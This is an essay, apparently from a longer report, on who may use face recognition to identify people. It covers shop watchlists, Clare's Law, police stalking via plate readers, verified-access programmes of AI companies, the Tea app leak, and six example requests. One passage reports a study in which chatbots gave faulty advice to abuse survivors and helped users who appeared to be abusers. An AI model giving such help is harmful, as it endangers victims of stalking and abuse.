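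A trespass notice is weaker evidence because the shop writes it. The notice tells someone to stay away and can give a date and a reason, so that person at least knows about the ban and can dispute it, unlike many people on Facewatch's list. But the notice doesn't show that the accusation is true or that it concerns safety, since Madison Square Garden could have served one on every lawyer it barred.

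### Asking the police or an advocate

A provider can also leave the search to people who can question the person asking. Clare's Law, a disclosure scheme in England and Wales, lets people ask police whether a partner has a history of abuse. Police can also tell a potential victim without being asked, and the UK government's guidance calls for a formal risk assessment throughout the process.

*Clare's Law 10 years on* (Hadjimatheou, 2025) reports that the scheme received 58,000 applications in 2024. It found that 82% of victims and survivors were satisfied, but in one place it gives this figure for those who received information, so the figure may exclude people whom police refused. About 5% of respondents said police had refused them on improper grounds, for example because the relationship was over. If that share holds nationally, that would be about 2,900 people a year.

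Wrongly telling someone they are safe can be worse than refusing to answer. Police in Wiltshire admitted that at least two victims had suffered serious injuries after officers wrongly told them they weren't at risk. Any service that returns "no match" can give the same false reassurance.

In South Australia, specialist domestic violence workers share the work with police. There, 99% of clients were satisfied, and none reported feeling frightened or alone. These figures measure how clients felt about the service, not how many attacks it prevented. Hadjimatheou still makes a strong case for copying the arrangement, because many victims distrust the police and a support worker can help them decide what to do with the information.

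Police can sometimes identify a stalker for a victim who might otherwise use a face search to find his name. Some forces had identified an online stalker but refused to name him to the victim before charging him, citing data protection. In December 2024 the head of the ICO said that telling her shouldn't break the law if the right safeguards are in place (MLex's *UK data protection law is no barrier* (2024)). The new Act allows ministers to issue guidance on how police should release the name. The guidance would encourage disclosure but not require it, so an officer could still refuse.

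Police officers can be stalkers too. Many American forces use cameras that read the number plates of passing cars. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reports dozens of cases in recent years of officers using them for stalking. In Wisconsin, an officer allegedly used the cameras to check whether his ex-girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These cases involved searches for cars, but an officer with access to face search would have the same opportunity to stalk someone.

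### Logs, and who reads them

One officer accused of following a former partner this way typed "investigation" as the reason for every search, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed*. The log recorded the searches, but nobody in his department noticed. The case became known when one of the victims looked up her number plate on a website that publishes such logs.

Other logs have worked better because people or software checked them. Morales reported for CNN that a Kentucky officer had allegedly tracked his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times by the time a new automated audit by the cameras' supplier, Flock Safety, flagged him. Shapiro (2026), in *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras*, reports that a North Carolina police department's own audit found 31 suspicious searches by one officer. An identification service should therefore ask for a case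 number that a second person can look up, and have an outsider review a sample of searches.

Letting victims check a log of face searches would be harder than letting them check a log of plate searches. Plate numbers can go on a public website, but stalkers could use a public log of faces to look people up. A service could instead let a woman confirm her identity with a selfie and see how often other people had searched for her face. A stalker could use the same function to learn that his victim had been looking for him, so the service would have to hide some searches for a time, perhaps those that an advocate had approved.

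A shop's watchlist software can enforce limits on evidence, retention and sharing, and delete any entry that a second employee hasn't confirmed in time. Two employees who collude can still get an innocent customer listed. An operator that runs its own system, as Madison Square Garden does, can switch the limits off, so someone outside the company needs the power to inspect them.

### Verified access

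AI companies already relax some restrictions for customers they have checked. Claude's safety filters may interrupt work such as malware analysis, which defenders need to do and attackers want help with. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets security professionals apply for fewer blocks. Applicants prove who they are, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. The company aims to respond within seven business days and places successful applicants in one of three tiers, only one of which is open to individuals. It generally keeps their data to watch for misuse and can narrow or withdraw access.

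Anthropic has a similar programme for life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits selected institutions after considering their governance and safety. In its application form for biology research, OpenAI asks about controls on insiders and channels for reporting misconduct. Neither company lists a programme for identifying people.

Cybersecurity is an imperfect model for allowing protective uses. A security tester can get permission from the system's owner, and Anthropic's rules depend heavily on that permission. A stalker won't agree to a search of his face, so someone else, such as the judge who issued an order against him or an independent reviewer, has to decide whether the search should override his interests.

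Credentials are also less informative for individuals than for firms. A firm can show that it does security work, but a passport doesn't show whether its holder is dangerous. An identity check may deter a stalker who doesn't want to leave his name, and it helps police afterwards, but it won't stop a man who believes he has a right to find his wife.

An identification programme would therefore do better to admit organisations, such as victim-support services, and to require evidence of a threat for each search. Each search should reveal no more than the case requires. If the victim already knows the man, it should produce only an alert. If she doesn't, his name should go to the police. The person searched for would need some way to complain, perhaps to a regulator that can see the case file even though he can't. The programme would remove any organisation that misused its access.

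Such a programme could easily exclude the people best placed to run it. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* counts only three clinics in the United States that specialise in this kind of abuse. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its cyber programme, and a refuge with four employees may struggle to meet a list of such requirements. A security company could easily meet them, but it works for whoever pays. Anthropic is already more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on their capabilities. The same concern applies to a security firm that works for singers and then for a litigious arena.

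### The documents victims hand over

Tea is an American app where women warn each other about men they have dated. It offers background checks and a reverse image search for finding fake profile pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Hackers Leak 72,000 Photos From Controversial Women-Only App ‘Tea’* (2025). To keep men out, the app required early users to submit selfies and identity documents, which the company said it would delete shortly after review, according to TechRound.

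Tea hadn't deleted the images from these checks. In July 2025 about 72,000 images leaked, including 13,000 selfies and photo IDs from the checks, Fortune (2025) reported. The rest came from posts, comments and direct messages. Willison (2025), in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, attributes the leak to an old, unprotected storage system and notes that many of the photos still contained embedded data, which can include where they were taken. No email addresses or phone numbers leaked, but an American driving licence usually shows a home address, so images collected to keep men away from these women could lead a man to their homes.

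A programme for stalking victims would hold more dangerous material, such as court orders, statements and perhaps a new address. An expert quoted by the Associated Press (2025) recommended looking for ways to verify people without IDs and securely discarding the data afterwards. An advocate could read the victim's order, hand it back and send the provider only a code with an expiry date, so that a stalker would learn nothing from the codes if the provider's database leaked.

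Using an outside company to check documents helps less than that. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona, an identity-checking firm, holds users' IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as during an appeal. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the process also creates a face template. The documents are still stored, along with many other people's. Anthropic accepts only a physical ID, not a copy, which is a sensible precaution against fraud but would exclude a woman whose husband keeps her passport.

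### Six requests

The controls suit different requests, and for some of them a model can offer only advice.

| Request | Control that fits best | What the asker could get |
|---|---|---|
| A shop uploads a violent offender | Limits on the list and a second check | An alert at its own doors |
| A shop uploads a critic | Limits on the list | Nothing |
| A victim asks if the face at her door is her abuser | Matching without naming, with an order if she has one | A warning of a possible match |
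| A user wants a stranger's name after harassment | Police or an advocate | The name, if police decide to release it |
| A user checks a dating photo | Matching without naming | Whether the photo appears under other names |
| A user wants an ex-partner's address | Courts or police | Delivery of legal papers, but no address |

A model that refuses to identify someone hasn't helped if the advice it gives instead puts the user in danger, and older models often gave bad advice. In the study of technology-facilitated abuse, experts found faults in 86% of 268 answers from four chatbots. They noted 80 times that an answer didn't warn that changing a device or account could provoke the abuser. All four chatbots could also help people whose questions suggested that they were the abusers, and the two built for survivors answered two thirds of such questions. The general models dated from 2024 and early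 2025, so current ones are probably better.

Suppose a store manager wants to add a man who punched a cashier to a face recognition watchlist. Where the law permits scanning, a specialist supplier could accept the entry if the manager provides the footage, a second person reviews it, and the entry has an expiry date. A general AI model can't build the face database under current rules, but it can draft the trespass notice, help the manager describe exactly what the man did, and plan what staff should do if he returns. People who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether protecting the cashier justifies scanning the other customers.

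**A critic.** The same manager uploads a photo of a woman who wrote a harsh review. If the form asks for an incident, he can type "abusive", so the second viewer has to ask for the footage. A model should decline to help with the entry and offer to help him answer the review. If she also threatened an employee, the threat may justify an entry. A woman who films cashiers at close range every Saturday is a harder case, because some people would call that harassment and others protest. Either way, the shop can ask her to leave, and the staff will recognise her without software by the third Saturday.

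A woman sends an AI model a picture from her doorbell camera and a photo of her former husband, and asks whether they show the same man. Of the six requests, this one has the best claim to an exception, because she already has both pictures and the man came to her door. But the model can't tell where a picture came from. A man whose wife has left him and dyed her hair could send a photo of a café in Leeds and ask whether she is the woman at the back table. If the model said yes, he would know to look for her in Leeds.

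A doorbell that compares only its own live picture with one saved face largely avoids this problem. A chat model should tell the woman to keep the door shut, call the emergency number if she feels threatened and save the recording. It should never tell her that the man isn't her former husband, because a hood or a bad angle can hide a match and she might open the door. Some people would still let the model report a possible match, which is reasonable if she can't see the picture well, but she can usually recognize him better than any software can.

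**A stranger's name.** A man follows a woman off a train, and she photographs him. The model can help her write down the time and place, ask the rail company not to delete its footage, and report him. If the harassment is online, she should save the messages before blocking him. In Britain she can also ask the police to tell her who he is once they know.

The disagreement is about what she may do if the police do nothing. It seems unfair to hold her to a procedure that has failed her. But a face search may give her an innocent man's name, and she would have no safe way to check it. An advocate could run the search for her and take a possible match to the police or to a lawyer who can apply for an order. That would be slower, and hardly anybody today has an advocate with access to face search.

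**A dating photo.** Current rules already let a model help a woman run a reverse image search and review the man's messages. People often recommend a video call too, but a scammer can now use a stolen photo to swap faces live. Asking him to turn his head may expose a crude swap. Firc and colleagues tested detection software, not human viewers, so she shouldn't treat a convincing call as proof of the man's identity.

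He could prove more by completing the dating app's selfie check, which would confirm that the pictures are his without revealing anything else. It is debatable whether she may also learn his real name. She is taking a physical risk by meeting him, but he has agreed only to a coffee, not to an investigation of his job and family. Asking for his surname is a reasonable first step, and if he refuses, she can choose not to meet him.

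The model should refuse to find an ex-partner's address, however convincing the user's story is, and it shouldn't offer a district or a likely relative instead. It can still help the user with privacy and court papers. In the United States, a parent can claim child support without learning where the other parent lives, because child-support agencies and courts can get the address from a federal locator service. The service generally withholds the address if a state has reported evidence of family violence.

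The most difficult case is a father who has a custody order and whose former wife has disappeared with their child. Some people would want the model to help because hours may matter, but police can search records that the model can't. They can also visit the house without telling him where it is, which may save her life if she ran because he was violent.
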